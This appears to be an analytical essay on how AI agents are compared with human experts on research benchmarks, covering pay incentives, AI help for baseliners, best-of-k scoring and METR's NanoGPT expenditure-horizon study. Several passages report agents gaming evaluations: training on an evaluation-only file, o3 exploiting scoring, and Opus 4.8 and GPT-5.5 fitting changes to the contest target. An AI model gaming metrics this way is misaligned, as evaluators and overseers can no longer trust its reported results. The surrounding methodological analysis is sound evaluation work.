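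A bonus for success can encourage people to give up on a task. Suppose a baseliner gets $400 for each task she solves, on top of her hourly pay. After four hours on a hard task, she thinks she has a one-in-five chance of solving it in the next four, so continuing is worth $80 in expected bonus. Starting a new task with a three-in-four chance of success in the same time would be worth $300, so she should switch if she can. These numbers are invented, but Kwa and colleagues describe the same effect. Their scheme encouraged contractors to guess quickly or give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. They also saw people in the recordings give up on tasks that seemed within their ability.

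This kind of quitting worsens the bias from dropped failures, because if slow workers leave before they finish, only the fast successes remain and the task's recorded length falls. The pay limit could have the same effect. HCAST's longest tasks are rated at 30 hours, and if METR paid for only eight hours on those too, few people would have had a reason to finish them.

Flat hourly pay, by contrast, gives people no reason to abandon a hard task, but it also gives them no reason to hurry, so recorded times may be too long. That would make agents look better, because the tasks they complete would seem longer. Becker discusses this worry about another METR study, a trial with experienced software developers that paid by the hour to resemble ordinary employment. He accepts that hourly pay could have weakened the incentive to finish quickly, but he saw no persuasive signs of this in the screen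 recordings.

The incentives for RE-Bench's baseliners are less clear. Kwa and colleagues say they came from the same pool and had the same incentives as HCAST's, with a few differences. But RE-Bench set no target, and the paper doesn't explain how a bonus for completing the task or finishing early would work without one. Incentives matter here because the pass mark is an average over runs of seven to nine hours. Anyone who stopped trying at hour five but stayed until the end would have lowered it. People who left early had no effect on it, whether they had given up or were happy with their score.

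In the benchmark behind *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026), at least three paid computing graduates timed themselves on each search or coding task, except for one group of programming problems where the researchers used published estimates. The researchers asked the graduates to work as quickly as they could without losing accuracy. Their times agreed well, with a coefficient of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement. This doesn't show that they were trying hard, because their times could have agreed just as well if they had all worked at a comfortable pace.

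We lack an experiment that gives the same tasks to similar people under different pay schemes. METR checked whether its results depended on the baseliners' ability by using only people it was confident in, and by using only the best or worst time for each task. The results largely held up. It lists no similar check for pay, so we don't know whether better incentives would change human scores a little or a lot.

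### Should baseliners have AI help?

Benchmarks differ on whether human participants may use AI tools. METR barred certain AI tools for HCAST and threw out attempts that used them, but allowed AI tools for RE-Bench. The graduates in the strategy-auctions study could use a search engine or a code editor but no language models. *AppSci-Bench* allowed Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, and its results show how much this choice affects what a baseline measures.

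In each AppSci-Bench task, a simulated client describes the job vaguely and gives the details only when asked. The agent's score is the average of three successful attempts.

| Task | Two people's scores | Agent's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Checking invoices | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Summarising customer calls | 0.45, 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Reviewing documents for compliance | 0.43, 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Making slides | 0.43, 0.64 | 0.70 |
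| Airline customer service | 0.56, 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Answering questions from customer data | 0.51, 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Bank customer service | 0.09, 0.21 | 0.09 |

The two people's scores differed by 0.17 on average, while their average differed from the agent's score by only 0.11. With two people per task, choosing different people could easily change whether the humans or the agent scored higher, even though everyone had the same AI model to help them.

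The clearest difference was in how much people asked the client. They uncovered 83% of the requirements, compared with 59% for Opus 4.8 on its own and 65% for the newer Opus 5. They typically went back to the client more than 20 times per attempt, whereas the agent tended to ask its questions first and then build. Continuing to question the client is plausibly what a person adds to the model.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate that contribution. The people used Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, while the agent ran the same model in the benchmark's own harness. On the benchmark's main measure, which rewards reliability across repeated builds, Opus 4.8 scored about 35% in that harness and 43% in Claude Code, where it used about three times as many tokens. So some of the people's advantage may have come from better software. The study also had no group of people working without AI, so it can't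 show how much the model helped them.

AI doesn't always make experts faster. In the METR trial that Becker describes, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real issues in projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each issue whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The trial used tools from early 2025, and METR has since found it hard to get a reliable estimate for newer ones. Baseliners also lack the familiarity these developers had with their projects. Becker thinks AI sped up his own work on smaller projects that he knew less well, which is closer to a baseliner's position.

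RE-Bench's baseliners were new to their tasks, so AI tools probably did raise their scores, as METR suspects. But nobody measured the effect, and developers' mistaken impressions in the trial suggest that asking the baseliners wouldn't settle it. The baseliners also had 2024 tools, so their scores are too low a bar for deciding whether an agent can replace researchers who have 2026 tools. Because they had AI help, their scores aren't a clean measure of unaided human skill either.

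Ideally, evaluators would randomly assign similar people to work with or without AI, and give the agent the same software as the group with AI. Using two groups doubles the number of human attempts, which is a lot of extra work when tasks take a full day. Evaluators who can run only one group should at least record which tools people had, including the version of any AI model.

### What evaluators should report

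McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for how AI developers report tests of dangerous capabilities. They wrote it for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, after consulting 23 experts, but they think it would be fairly easy to extend to other areas, including AI self-improvement. The standard grades how completely developers report a test. It doesn't grade whether the test was any good. For a human baseline, it has these requirements:

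| Subject | Minimum | For full credit, also |
|---|---|---|
| The people | How many took part and their qualifications, including the field of any "experts" | How the evaluators recruited them, and anything about recruitment that could bias the sample |
| Their performance | Suitable summary statistics, such as an average | A measure of uncertainty, the reason for choosing those statistics, and any important differences between the human test and the AI test |
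| The conditions | The time allowed and the resources people could use | How the evaluators motivated people, how long they actually spent, and any problems such as poor effort |

Developers who don't use a human baseline have to explain why and offer another way to interpret the score, such as a comparison with a stronger model or thresholds set by an expert panel. McCaslin and colleagues warn that evaluators can underestimate people as easily as models. If people have too little time, poor tools or weak incentives, the baseline will be too low and the model will look more dangerous than it is.

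METR's time-horizon paper would do fairly well by this standard. Kwa and colleagues describe their baseliners' backgrounds, bonuses and tools, and disclose that some people gave up. Their account of the baselines gives the number of attempts but not the number of people who made them, which matters because ten attempts by one person are weaker evidence about experts in general than ten attempts by ten people. AppSci-Bench reports every person's score, the time limit and the AI tools, but its description of the baseline leaves out pay.

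The hour-equivalents in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 would fail most of the minimum requirements, because the card gives so little information about the people behind them. If they are estimates by Anthropic's staff, the standard would treat them as an alternative to a human baseline, and Anthropic would have to explain how it arrived at them.

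## Best-of-k scoring

Two attempts at the same research task rarely get the same score, whether people or agents make them, so an evaluator with several scores for each side must combine them. Averaging is the obvious way, but an established alternative is *best-of-k*, which keeps only the highest score from $k$ independent attempts. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) write in *Identical Runs, Different Results* that RE-Bench combined repeated attempts this way at different time budgets.

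Best-of-$k$ scoring counts $k$ attempts of $h$ hours each as a budget of $k \times h$ hours. Four eight-hour attempts then give a 32-hour score, which would explain how RE-Bench has human results at 32 hours even though its baseliners had an eight-hour limit. The attempts must come from different people, so the human score at 32 hours would be the best result of four experts who each worked for one day. One expert working for four days might do better by building on the first day's results, or worse if they weren't the strongest of the four.

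### How much extra attempts add

Suppose a competitor's scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected highest score in $k$ attempts is

$$\mu + \sigma \kappa_k, \qquad \kappa_k = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \, k \, \varphi(x) \, \Phi(x)^{k-1} \, dx,$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard bell curve and $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that one draw from it falls below $x$. All $k$ draws fall below $x$ with probability $\Phi(x)^k$, and the integral averages the highest draw using the density that follows from this. The number $\kappa_k$ is how many standard deviations the best attempt lies above an average one.

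| Attempts ($k$) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\kappa_k$ | 0 | 0.56 | 1.03 | 1.77 | 2.34 |

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives the values for 4 and 16 attempts. The values for 2 and 64 attempts are half the expected gap between the highest and lowest draws, calculated with the formulas in Cook's *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026). Going from one attempt to four raises the expected best score by 1.03 standard deviations, but going from 16 to 64 raises it by only 0.57.

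Real scores roughly follow the formula. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka gave agents a working program that predicts which US flights will leave late, and let them edit its training code. They ran three agents on two models 52 times each, and scored every result on a million flights that no agent saw. The score was AUC, the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. The standard deviation between runs of the same agent and model was typically 0.0107, so the formula predicts a gain of about 0.009 from keeping the best of three runs and 0.016 from keeping the best of ten. After the researchers excluded runs that broke the rules, the measured gains were 0.0081 and 0.0136. The shortfall is larger for ten runs, probably because the data limit how accurate a program can be and the best runs cluster just below that limit. The formula may therefore overstate the gain from 64 attempts.

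On pass/fail tasks, the equivalent of best-of-k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts passes. An agent that passes 10% of the time has an 81% chance ($1 - 0.9^{16}$) of passing at least once in 16 independent attempts. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, call this an optimistic bound on an agent's performance. They suggest considering it alongside a pessimistic bound, the chance that all $k$ attempts pass.

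### A crossover without any learning

Best-of-k can produce a crossover between agents and people even if neither gets better with time. In this invented example, a score of 0 is the starting solution and 1 is a strong reference solution. An agent's runs last 30 minutes and score 0.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Human attempts last eight hours and score 0.6 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4.

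| Budget | Agent attempts | Agent's expected best | Human attempts | People's expected best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt each | 1 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 8 hours | 16 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 16 hours | 32 | 0.82 | 2 | 0.83 |
| 32 hours | 64 | 0.90 | 4 | 1.01 |

People score far higher than the agent on single attempts. With eight hours each, the agent leads because it gets 16 chances at a good result and the person gets one. The two are almost level at 16 hours, and people are ahead again at 32.

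Between 8 and 32 hours, the human score rises faster than the agent's because going from one attempt to four helps more than going from 16 to 64, and because human scores are more spread out. The results at those two times could be misread as the agent running out of ideas while people go on learning, but no person in the example works for more than a day, and the agent's last run is no better on average than its first.

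The comparison depends heavily on the spread of the human scores. If their standard deviation were 0.2 instead of 0.4, people's best of four at 32 hours would be 0.81, and the agent would lead at every budget from eight hours up, with no crossover. Recruitment affects this spread, so an evaluator who hires a mix of brilliant and mediocre experts will get a higher human score at 32 hours than one who hires people of similar ability, even if both groups have the same average at eight hours.

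The example shows that a crossover between two best-of-k curves isn't enough evidence that people make better use of long tasks, though it doesn't show that RE-Bench's crossover arose the same way.

### Luck in the highest score

The example so far assumes that scores measure the quality of the work exactly. In practice, the same training script can reach a different loss each time it runs, and an AI judge may grade the same work differently if asked twice. Picking the highest score then favours attempts that were scored luckily as well as good ones. This causes *selection bias from noise*, where the highest score tends to overstate how good the winning attempt is.

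Suppose scoring noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is part of the agent's spread of 0.3. Variances add, so the noise accounts for 0.01 of a total variance of 0.09, which is one ninth. On average, one ninth of the winner's lead over a typical run is then luck. The best of 16 runs scores 0.53 more than the agent's mean, and a ninth of that is about 0.06. The run that scored 0.73 is therefore truly worth about 0.67. This is the overstatement formula in Hu and Tang's paper, which for independent noise is

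$$\text{overstatement} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}{\sigma^2} \times \sigma \kappa_k.$$

A person's single attempt has no such bias, because nobody selected it for its score. With a noise level of 0.1, the agent still leads at eight hours, but by less, 0.67 to 0.60. If the noise level were 0.2, noise would make up four ninths of the variance, and the corrected score of the agent's best run would be only about 0.50. That would put people ahead, even though the recorded scores would be the same.

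Hu and Tang tested a version of the formula on language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model proposed four rewrites, and the software kept the best one if it beat the current instructions on a small set of test questions. With 16 questions, the first rewrites to be kept scored too high by an average of 9.1 percentage points, and the formula predicted 9.0. With 64 questions, they scored 3.2 points too high, and the formula predicted 3.8. The formula was accurate only on average, and individual settings differed from its predictions by several points. The bias grew when the same questions were reused over many rounds. Final scores exceeded accuracy on fresh questions by 13 to 20 points with 16 questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

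The bias can also arise within one attempt, because an agent that runs many experiments and builds on whichever scored best is selecting among noisy results. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined agents working on a training speedrun, where repeating an experiment changed the result by more than most modifications did. Of the 324 experiments that followed up on an apparent improvement, 194 built on one that wasn't real. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar pattern in software that repeatedly modifies an agent and keeps the better-scoring versions. The original runs scored each version once per task. When the researchers scored every version eight times, most of the recorded gains disappeared.

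The remedy is to use one measurement to choose the winner and a new one to report its score. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026), for example, three winning versions of a harness scored 0.316, 0.327 and 0.323 when the researchers chose them, but 0.282, 0.288 and 0.305 when measured again. The researchers report only the fresh scores as results. METR re-ran its agents' NanoGPT solutions for the same reason. This can take little extra work, since only the winner needs a second score, but that score can be noisy too. Hu and Tang found that 64 fresh questions removed the bias on average but left single estimates wrong by about six points.

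Measuring the selected run a second time corrects the reported score but doesn't improve the choice of run. In the example with noise of 0.1, the best of the 16 runs has a true score of about 0.70, but the run with the highest measured score has a true score of 0.67 on average, because luck sometimes gives a worse run the highest score.

Re-measurement also doesn't catch cheating, because a run that broke the rules will usually score well the second time too. In the flight experiment, ten of the 312 runs broke the rules on using data, for example by training on an evaluation-only file. The seven highest scores all came from these ten runs. If every run had the same 7-in-312 chance of being one of those top-scoring rule-breakers, the best of 16 would be a rule-breaking run about 30% of the time, and the best of 64 about 77% of the time. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka therefore reject rule-breaking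 runs before choosing the best. They also point to METR's evaluation of OpenAI's o3, in which 7 of 164 attempts on one set of tasks exploited the scoring. Counting those seven would have put o3 well above the human experts.

### Does the rule favour agents?

Critics of best-of-k can point out that it rewards agents for making short attempts, many of which fit into one working day. Those attempts are also cheap. At the prices in the earlier example of equal budgets, $14 an hour for an agent and $152 for an expert, the cost of one expert's day would buy 174 half-hour agent runs. The best of those would score about 1.0, against 0.60 for the expert. If budgets were matched on money, the crossover would move from about two expert-days to about ten, although this relies on the bell curve being accurate for far more runs than anyone usually makes.

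Agents' attempts also vary a lot, and best-of-k scoring rewards variation. An agent that scored 0.5 every time would have a best-of-16 score of 0.5, while the erratic agent in the example, with a mean of 0.2, gets 0.73. Anyone who wanted to run an agent once and use the result would prefer the steady one.

The defence of best-of-k scoring is that a laboratory can run an agent many times. It can start 16 copies in the evening and keep the best result in the morning, so the best of 16 is a fair description of what it can get for the money. METR treats best-of-n as one way of getting good performance from an agent, like the choice of harness. Hiring 16 experts to do the same job and discarding 15 of the results would usually be too expensive, so if best-of-k scoring favours agents, that is partly because copying an agent is cheaper than hiring another person.

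This reply depends on the laboratory having a cheap and reliable way to recognise the best attempt. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the scores the laboratory uses to choose and the true quality of the attempts. If we now treat the agent's whole spread of 0.3 as real differences in quality, the chosen run is worth on average

$$0.2 + \rho \times 0.3 \times 1.77.$$

A perfect judge ($\rho = 1$) gets the full 0.73. A judge who can't tell good runs from bad ($\rho = 0$) picks at random and gets 0.2, no matter how many runs there are. The laboratory needs a $\rho$ of about 0.75 for 16 agent runs to be worth as much as one attempt by the expert. In METR's pull-request experiment, maintainers' grades for the same work correlated at about 90% and contractors' at 50–60%. If those figures are a rough guide to $\rho$, maintainers could pick a run worth more than the expert's attempt, but contractors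 could not.

Judging also has to be quick. If an expert needs half an hour to assess each of the 16 runs, choosing the best takes eight hours, which is as long as the expert would need to do the task. The agent's budget should include these hours.

The flight task meets the condition well. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka chose the best of several runs using an evaluation file that the agents could see, and compared this with choosing directly on the hidden flights. The average difference was at most 0.00005 AUC, because scoring noise was about twenty times smaller than the differences between runs. RE-Bench seems to meet the condition too, at least in part. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports that most RE-Bench tasks give agents a function that scores their performance. An agent on such a task could make many attempts and submit the best one without help from the evaluator.

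A good score on the chosen measure may still not be what the laboratory wants. In the flight experiment, the programs kept only a third of their improvement over the starting code when tested on flights from the following year.

Much research has no scoring function, which makes it harder to choose the best of several attempts. METR quotes a finding by Brown and colleagues that, without automatic checks, common ways of picking an answer from many samples stop improving after several hundred samples. A substitute for a scoring function can take a lot of work to build. In PaperBench, an AI judge marks attempts to replicate 20 papers against a list of weighted requirements for each paper. Each list took several weeks to write, with help from one of the paper's authors. The AI judge makes some mistakes and costs about $66 per attempt, while Starace and colleagues put the cost of a human grader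 at $1,200. Grading 16 attempts would cost about $1,050 with the AI judge or $19,200 with a human. Competitors never see the requirements, so an agent can't use them to pick its own best attempt. If an evaluator picked for it, the agent's score would include help that a laboratory working on a new problem would not have.

### PaperBench's human baseline

Best-of-k can also favour people, as it did in PaperBench. Starace and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, recruited eight people who held or were pursuing a doctorate in machine learning, and screened them with a technical test. Participants replicated four of the 20 papers, with three independent attempts at each. The researchers assigned people to the papers they felt most confident about replicating, so participants probably knew more about the subfield than a randomly chosen expert would. They could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT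 and GitHub Copilot, and each had one graphics processor.

The participants worked part-time over four weeks. After one week the researchers graded all three attempts at each paper and paid for only the best one to continue. They called the best attempt's score the "expert" score. The hours on the timesheets included time when experiments ran unattended overnight.

The researchers compared these people with OpenAI's o1 model, which ran for 36 hours in a harness that stopped it from finishing early. The agent led in the early hours, when people were probably still reading the paper, but its score mostly levelled off after the first hour. People overtook it after 24 hours. One of the human attempts ended then, so the final comparison covers only three papers. On those, people scored 41.4% after 48 hours and o1 scored 26.6%. Starace and colleagues note that the same pattern, with agents ahead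 early and people ahead later, had appeared in RE-Bench.

However, the human score is the best of three people's attempts, while o1's is probably the average of three runs. The chart comparing them gives o1's scores with a standard error of the mean over three repeats, which implies that they are averages. Starace and colleagues also report the models' main results as averages over runs.

The paper's full results list three 12-hour runs of o1 in the same harness on each of the 20 papers. o1 scores 24.4% when the runs are averaged and 29.8% when only the best run on each paper counts. If best-of-three scoring added the same 5.4 points in the three-paper comparison, o1 would score about 32%, and the human lead would shrink from about 15 points to about nine. The uneven scoring therefore exaggerates the lead but is unlikely to explain all of it.

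PaperBench's way of counting hours also favors the human baseline. It counts only the 48 hours worked by the person whose attempt continued and leaves out the hours the other two spent in the first week. The $k \times h$ rule would include them. If all three people had worked equally long up to the crossover, their 24 hours each would count as 72. Counted this way, the crossover would come later than 24 hours, and later still if o1 were also scored on the best of its three runs.

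The design limits selection bias from noise because the first-week grades decided which person continued, but the 48-hour score came from a later version of the work. A lucky first-week grade therefore didn't carry over into the final result. Under a standard like STREAM, developers get full credit only if they disclose important differences between the human and AI tests, so they would need to state clearly how each side's attempts became a single score.

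The uneven treatment makes o1's early lead more convincing, because in the first hours its average run beat the best of three people working on the papers they felt most confident about. The size of the later human lead is less certain, and o1 is a model from 2024.

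## Why agents lead on small budgets and people on large ones

In RE-Bench and PaperBench, agents led in the early hours and people overtook them later. One explanation is that agents lack some ability that people have, and a larger budget exposes the gap. Another is that the evaluators' choices, such as hiring people who had never seen the task, would produce this pattern even if abilities were similar. Both explanations could be partly right, because agents may lead early and fall behind later for different reasons.

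### The skill explanation

On this account, agents quickly find shallow improvements, such as a better setting or a faster library call. When those run out, extra spending helps a person more than an agent, because the person can also find deeper improvements. The crossover then reflects a limit in the agent's ability that spending more on the same agent won't remove.

There is good evidence that agents find shallow improvements quickly. Cunningham and Shetty describe how the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy left an agent to tune a small language model's training code for about two days. The agent tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that worked, which cut training time by about 11%. Most were adjustments such as new constants in the optimiser (the rule that updates a model as it trains), though Karpathy had missed them when he tuned the code by hand. On AlgoTune, a benchmark of numerical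 programs, an agent made one program 142 times faster by replacing plain Python with calls to an existing library.

It is harder to show that agents never find deeper ideas, or that people usually do. In April 2026 METR sorted all 77 records set so far in the NanoGPT speedrun by how obvious the idea behind each one was. Four records credited an AI agent alongside a person, and METR classed none of them as deep. But these records looked much like recent ones by people alone, and nobody knows how much compute the agents used or how often they failed first. One of the agents also noticed that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months.

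Shallow ideas also matter more than the word "shallow" suggests. People and agents together had made training 31 times faster by then. Shallow and moderate ideas account for a factor of about 21, and deeper ideas for the remaining factor of about 1.5. An agent that could find only shallow and moderate ideas would have been useful for most of the contest's history.

The most important claim for explaining the crossover is that agents' returns fall faster than people's. Cunningham (2026), in *Expenditure on Agents*, argues that agents can generally either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all. If few tasks lie in between, an agent finishes the ones it can do and then stops making progress. Ord's chart fits this, since the agents' curves flatten and the human line does not. So does the analysis in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine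 Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where performance stops improving beyond some number of tokens for models from every release period.

Agents may keep improving with larger budgets for longer than many tests suggest, though. For *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute gave agents much larger budgets than usual. Agents solved about 8% of its narrow cybersecurity tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens. For one recent model, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the tasks it could complete 80% of the time from around 40 minutes to around four hours. An evaluator who stopped at the lower limit would have underestimated what the model could do.

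Those numbers still show falling returns, since agents given twenty times the tokens could handle tasks only six times as long. As on Ord's chart, a person's line would be straight by definition. AISI's results therefore support the claim that agents' returns fall faster than people's on this measure, but not that agents hit a fixed ceiling. The results also cover work where agents can check their own output. On a set of health questions, every model levelled off within its usual budget.

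MIRI found that the largest useful token budget has grown over time, so the most defensible version of the skill explanation is that agents have a limit that rises from one generation to the next.

### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty turned the skill explanation into a small mathematical model, in which a person and a robot pick apples from the same tree. The apples stand for improvements that nobody has found yet. The robot picks quickly and cheaply, but it can only reach the lower branches.

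Let $\lambda$ be the share of the apples within the agent's reach. Let $x_H$ and $x_A$ be the spending on people and agents, and let $r_H$ and $r_A$ be the rates at which that spending finds unpicked apples. Then

$$\text{apples remaining} = \lambda e^{-r_H x_H - r_A x_A} + (1-\lambda)e^{-r_H x_H}.$$

The left-hand term covers the low apples, which both agents and people can pick, and the right-hand term covers the high ones, which only people can pick. The exponentials come from assuming that each dollar spent yields a constant fraction of the apples still within reach.

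Suppose the agent can reach 30% of the apples ($\lambda = 0.3$). Per $1,000 of spending, its rate is 1 and the person's is 0.05. These numbers are invented. If each works alone on a full tree, they pick the following shares:

| Spending | Person | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 4.9% | 19.0% |
| $3,000 | 13.9% | 28.5% |
| $7,100 | 30% | 30% |
| $20,000 | 63.2% | 30% |

The table illustrates one of the model's three predictions, that agents do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones. The agent leads at the start whenever $\lambda r_A$ is greater than $r_H$, and people must eventually overtake it as long as $\lambda$ is below 1. But Cunningham and Shetty assume that $\lambda$ is below 1, so the model doesn't explain why agents have a limit. The crossovers in RE-Bench and PaperBench can't confirm the model either, because it was built to produce a crossover.

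Another prediction is that earlier human work doesn't change how an agent compares with a person. People pick the same share of the low apples as of the high ones, so the agent can still reach 30% of whatever they leave. If progress is measured as a share of the remaining apples, the crossover stays at $7,100 even after people have picked half the apples on the tree.

The model's most useful prediction is that earlier work by agents does make a difference. After the agent in the example has spent $3,000, only about 2% of the remaining apples are low ones. A second identical agent would then pick more slowly than the person from its first dollar, so its crossover would be at zero. This is why running an agent twice doesn't double the gain, even if the agent beats a person for $1,000. In the example, the agent's second $3,000 adds only 1.4 percentage points, while the person's second $3,000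 adds 12.

The crossover is also the wrong place to switch from agents to people. Someone who can hire both should stop paying for the agent once the next dollar would pick more apples if spent on a person, which happens at

$$x_A = \frac{1}{r_A}\ln\!\left[\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\left(\frac{r_A}{r_H}-1\right)\right].$$

In the example this is about $2,100, less than a third of the way to the crossover.

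Cunningham and Shetty note that the model has everyone searching at random, while real people direct their attention to promising places, and that it leaves out the scarce computing that experiments need. Their estimate of how far agents could reach in March 2026 is very rough, at about a week of professional labour in one passage and around a month in another.

### The design explanation

Part of the design explanation is that people spend hours reading and setting up, which Starace and colleagues suggest may have slowed PaperBench's participants. Learning can take much longer than a few hours. One prolific speedrun contributor told METR that his first record took about 70 hours, most of which he spent learning the code and the submission process. His last took about ten minutes, though he called that unrepresentative.

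RE-Bench's baseliners had eight hours in total, so they could not spread the time they spent learning over later records. Their scores after two hours may mostly reflect how fast a newcomer can get started. An agent is a newcomer too, but it reads quickly, which is an advantage over someone hired for a single job. That speed matters much less to a laboratory whose staff already know the code.

However, reading time can't explain why agents fall behind on large budgets. It lowers human scores at every budget, so prepared people would probably overtake agents sooner. If anything, this flaw makes the agents' deficit on large budgets look too small.

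People work in long blocks, which could affect the comparison at both small and large budgets. A person's attempt takes a day, while an agent can restart every half hour and keep its best result. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs Use Adequate Labor*, a blog post by METR staff, joelbkr reports that an agent's score typically levels off within a single attempt on RE-Bench. METR's researchers expected the best score over many attempts to level off too, but it kept rising as they added attempts. So an evaluator will see a plateau when extending one run but not when restarting the agent.

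Restarts alone can produce a crossover, as the invented best-of-$k$ example showed, so RE-Bench's human score at 32 hours is weak evidence that people keep learning.

A poor harness could also make agents look worse at high spending, because an agent may stop early or waste money. In PostTrainBench, a benchmark that gives agents ten hours to improve a language model by training it further, Sonnet 4.5 and some of OpenAI's Codex models stopped after two to four hours on average. Longer runs scored higher, which suggests that these agents could have done better by continuing, although the agents that worked longest may simply have been better.

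The apple-picking model helps separate two kinds of harness problem. If the harness makes the agent's work three times as expensive, the crossover in the example falls only from $7,100 to about $6,000, because the agent has already picked nearly everything it can reach. At five times the expense, it falls to about $2,500. A harness that stops the agent from finding improvements it could otherwise find is a worse problem, because it lowers $\lambda$, and an evaluator who tries only one harness can't distinguish that from a lack of ability.

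### METR's NanoGPT study

METR's July 2026 study measured the crossover between agents and people on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which contributors try to reduce the time needed to train a small language model to a fixed level of prediction error on eight GPUs. They cut it from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes by April 2026, across 82 records. METR expresses the crossover in dollars, as an *expenditure horizon*.

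To find the budget at which people overtake agents, METR needed to estimate how long people take to achieve a given speed-up. It interviewed two contributors who had set 25 of the records and asked them about six in detail. They estimated that each of the six took between 5 and 40 hours. The total was 142 hours for a combined speed-up of 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1%.

METR then asked Claude Opus 4.6 to use the code changes, discussions and logs to estimate the hours behind every record. Its estimates averaged about 10 hours for each 1%. They were only weakly related to the hours contributors had reported, and generally lower. For one record, the contributor reported 40 hours, including a lot of reading, but Claude estimated about 7 because the final change to the code was small.

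METR therefore multiplied the judge's estimates by 1.58, the ratio between the two totals. This gave about 16 hours for each 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500.

METR gives a 95% interval of 1.07 to 2.62 for this correction factor. If that factor were the only uncertainty, the price of a 1% speed-up would lie between about $1,600 and $3,900. But the interval is based on six records from two people, and it can't account for work that both of them left out. One contributor had spent about 500 more hours over the year thinking and talking about the speedrun. Spread over his 18 records, that is about 28 hours each, more than the average of 24 hours the two contributors reported for the work itself.

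METR also leaves out people who tried and never set a record, and the researchers whose published ideas contributors borrowed. All of these omissions make human progress look cheaper than it is. Leaving out computing costs matters less, because the two contributors spent $3,000 to $4,000 each across all their records, under a tenth of the value of their time.

METR assumes that each further 1% improvement costs a person the same amount. This roughly matched the records from January 2025 onwards, which surprised METR because it expected improvements to get harder to find. Earlier records cost only about $200 per 1%, since contributors were mostly importing known techniques. METR doubts that the cost would stay constant over a wider range.

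To test the agents, METR ran six models once each, starting from the March 2026 record, a training time of 85.56 seconds. Each run had a budget of up to about $10,000. Training times vary between runs, so METR re-ran every claimed improvement at least 40 times.

The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise. They disappeared when METR measured them again, so both models had horizons of zero. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, which METR equates to one or two human contributions. METR's error bands cover noise in the scores, but METR ran each model only once, so the bands don't cover variation between attempts by the same model.

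### How much of the result survives a different human price

METR recalculated the horizons of the two strongest models under three assumptions about the cost of human progress. Dividing each horizon by the price gives the speed-up at which the agent and the person would be level:

| Human cost of a 1% speed-up | Opus 4.8's horizon | Speed-up there | GPT-5.5's horizon | Speed-up there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
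| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.3% | $2,300 | 0.9% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.4% | $9,400 | 0.9% |

The budget at which people overtake agents depends heavily on the price of human work. A tenfold change in that price changes Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 120. When human progress is cheap, people overtake the agent before its experiments have led to gains.

Between $2,500 and $10,000 the speed-up hardly changes, because the agents had almost stopped improving. The horizon in that range is little more than the agent's total gain multiplied by the assumed price of human work. Opus 4.8's horizon of $14,400, which is larger than its run's budget, means that a person would need about that much money to match a gain the agent had already made.

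METR says the models' order stays roughly the same across the three prices. Opus 4.8 is ahead at two of them and GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead at $1,000, so these data don't settle which is better. The gap between these two and the two oldest models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, is more certain. The older models made no real progress, so their horizons are zero whatever people cost.

METR thinks its harness was inefficient and expects a better one to cut costs without changing the horizon much. The table supports this at $2,500. Even if Opus 4.8 had made its entire 1.5% gain at no cost, a person could match it for $3,750, so the horizon couldn't have been higher than that. At $1,000 the equivalent limit is $1,500, more than twelve times the measured horizon, so a better harness could make a large difference there.

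METR also thinks a better harness is unlikely to lead to larger speed-ups, but it has less evidence for this. In an earlier version of the experiment, each agent had eight GPUs instead of 32, and the agents with more GPUs seemed to METR to try slightly more ambitious experiments.

### Which changes were worth keeping

A speed-up counts in the contest only if the maintainer accepts the code, so METR asked the maintainer to review ten changes by Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The maintainer would have merged seven and called three of those good optimisations. GPT-5.5, for example, measured how long each part of a training step took and rewrote the code that loads the data. Opus 4.8 gave a larger share of the training steps to the final stage, which cut about 60 steps.

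One of the three rejected changes had no effect on speed. The other two were too closely fitted to the contest's target. Opus 4.8 extended training past its planned end and stopped it as soon as the model reached the required score, and GPT-5.5 froze part of the model once it was very close to that score. METR treats these two changes as a special case of cheating on the metric, though the maintainer thought some of the underlying techniques were reasonable.

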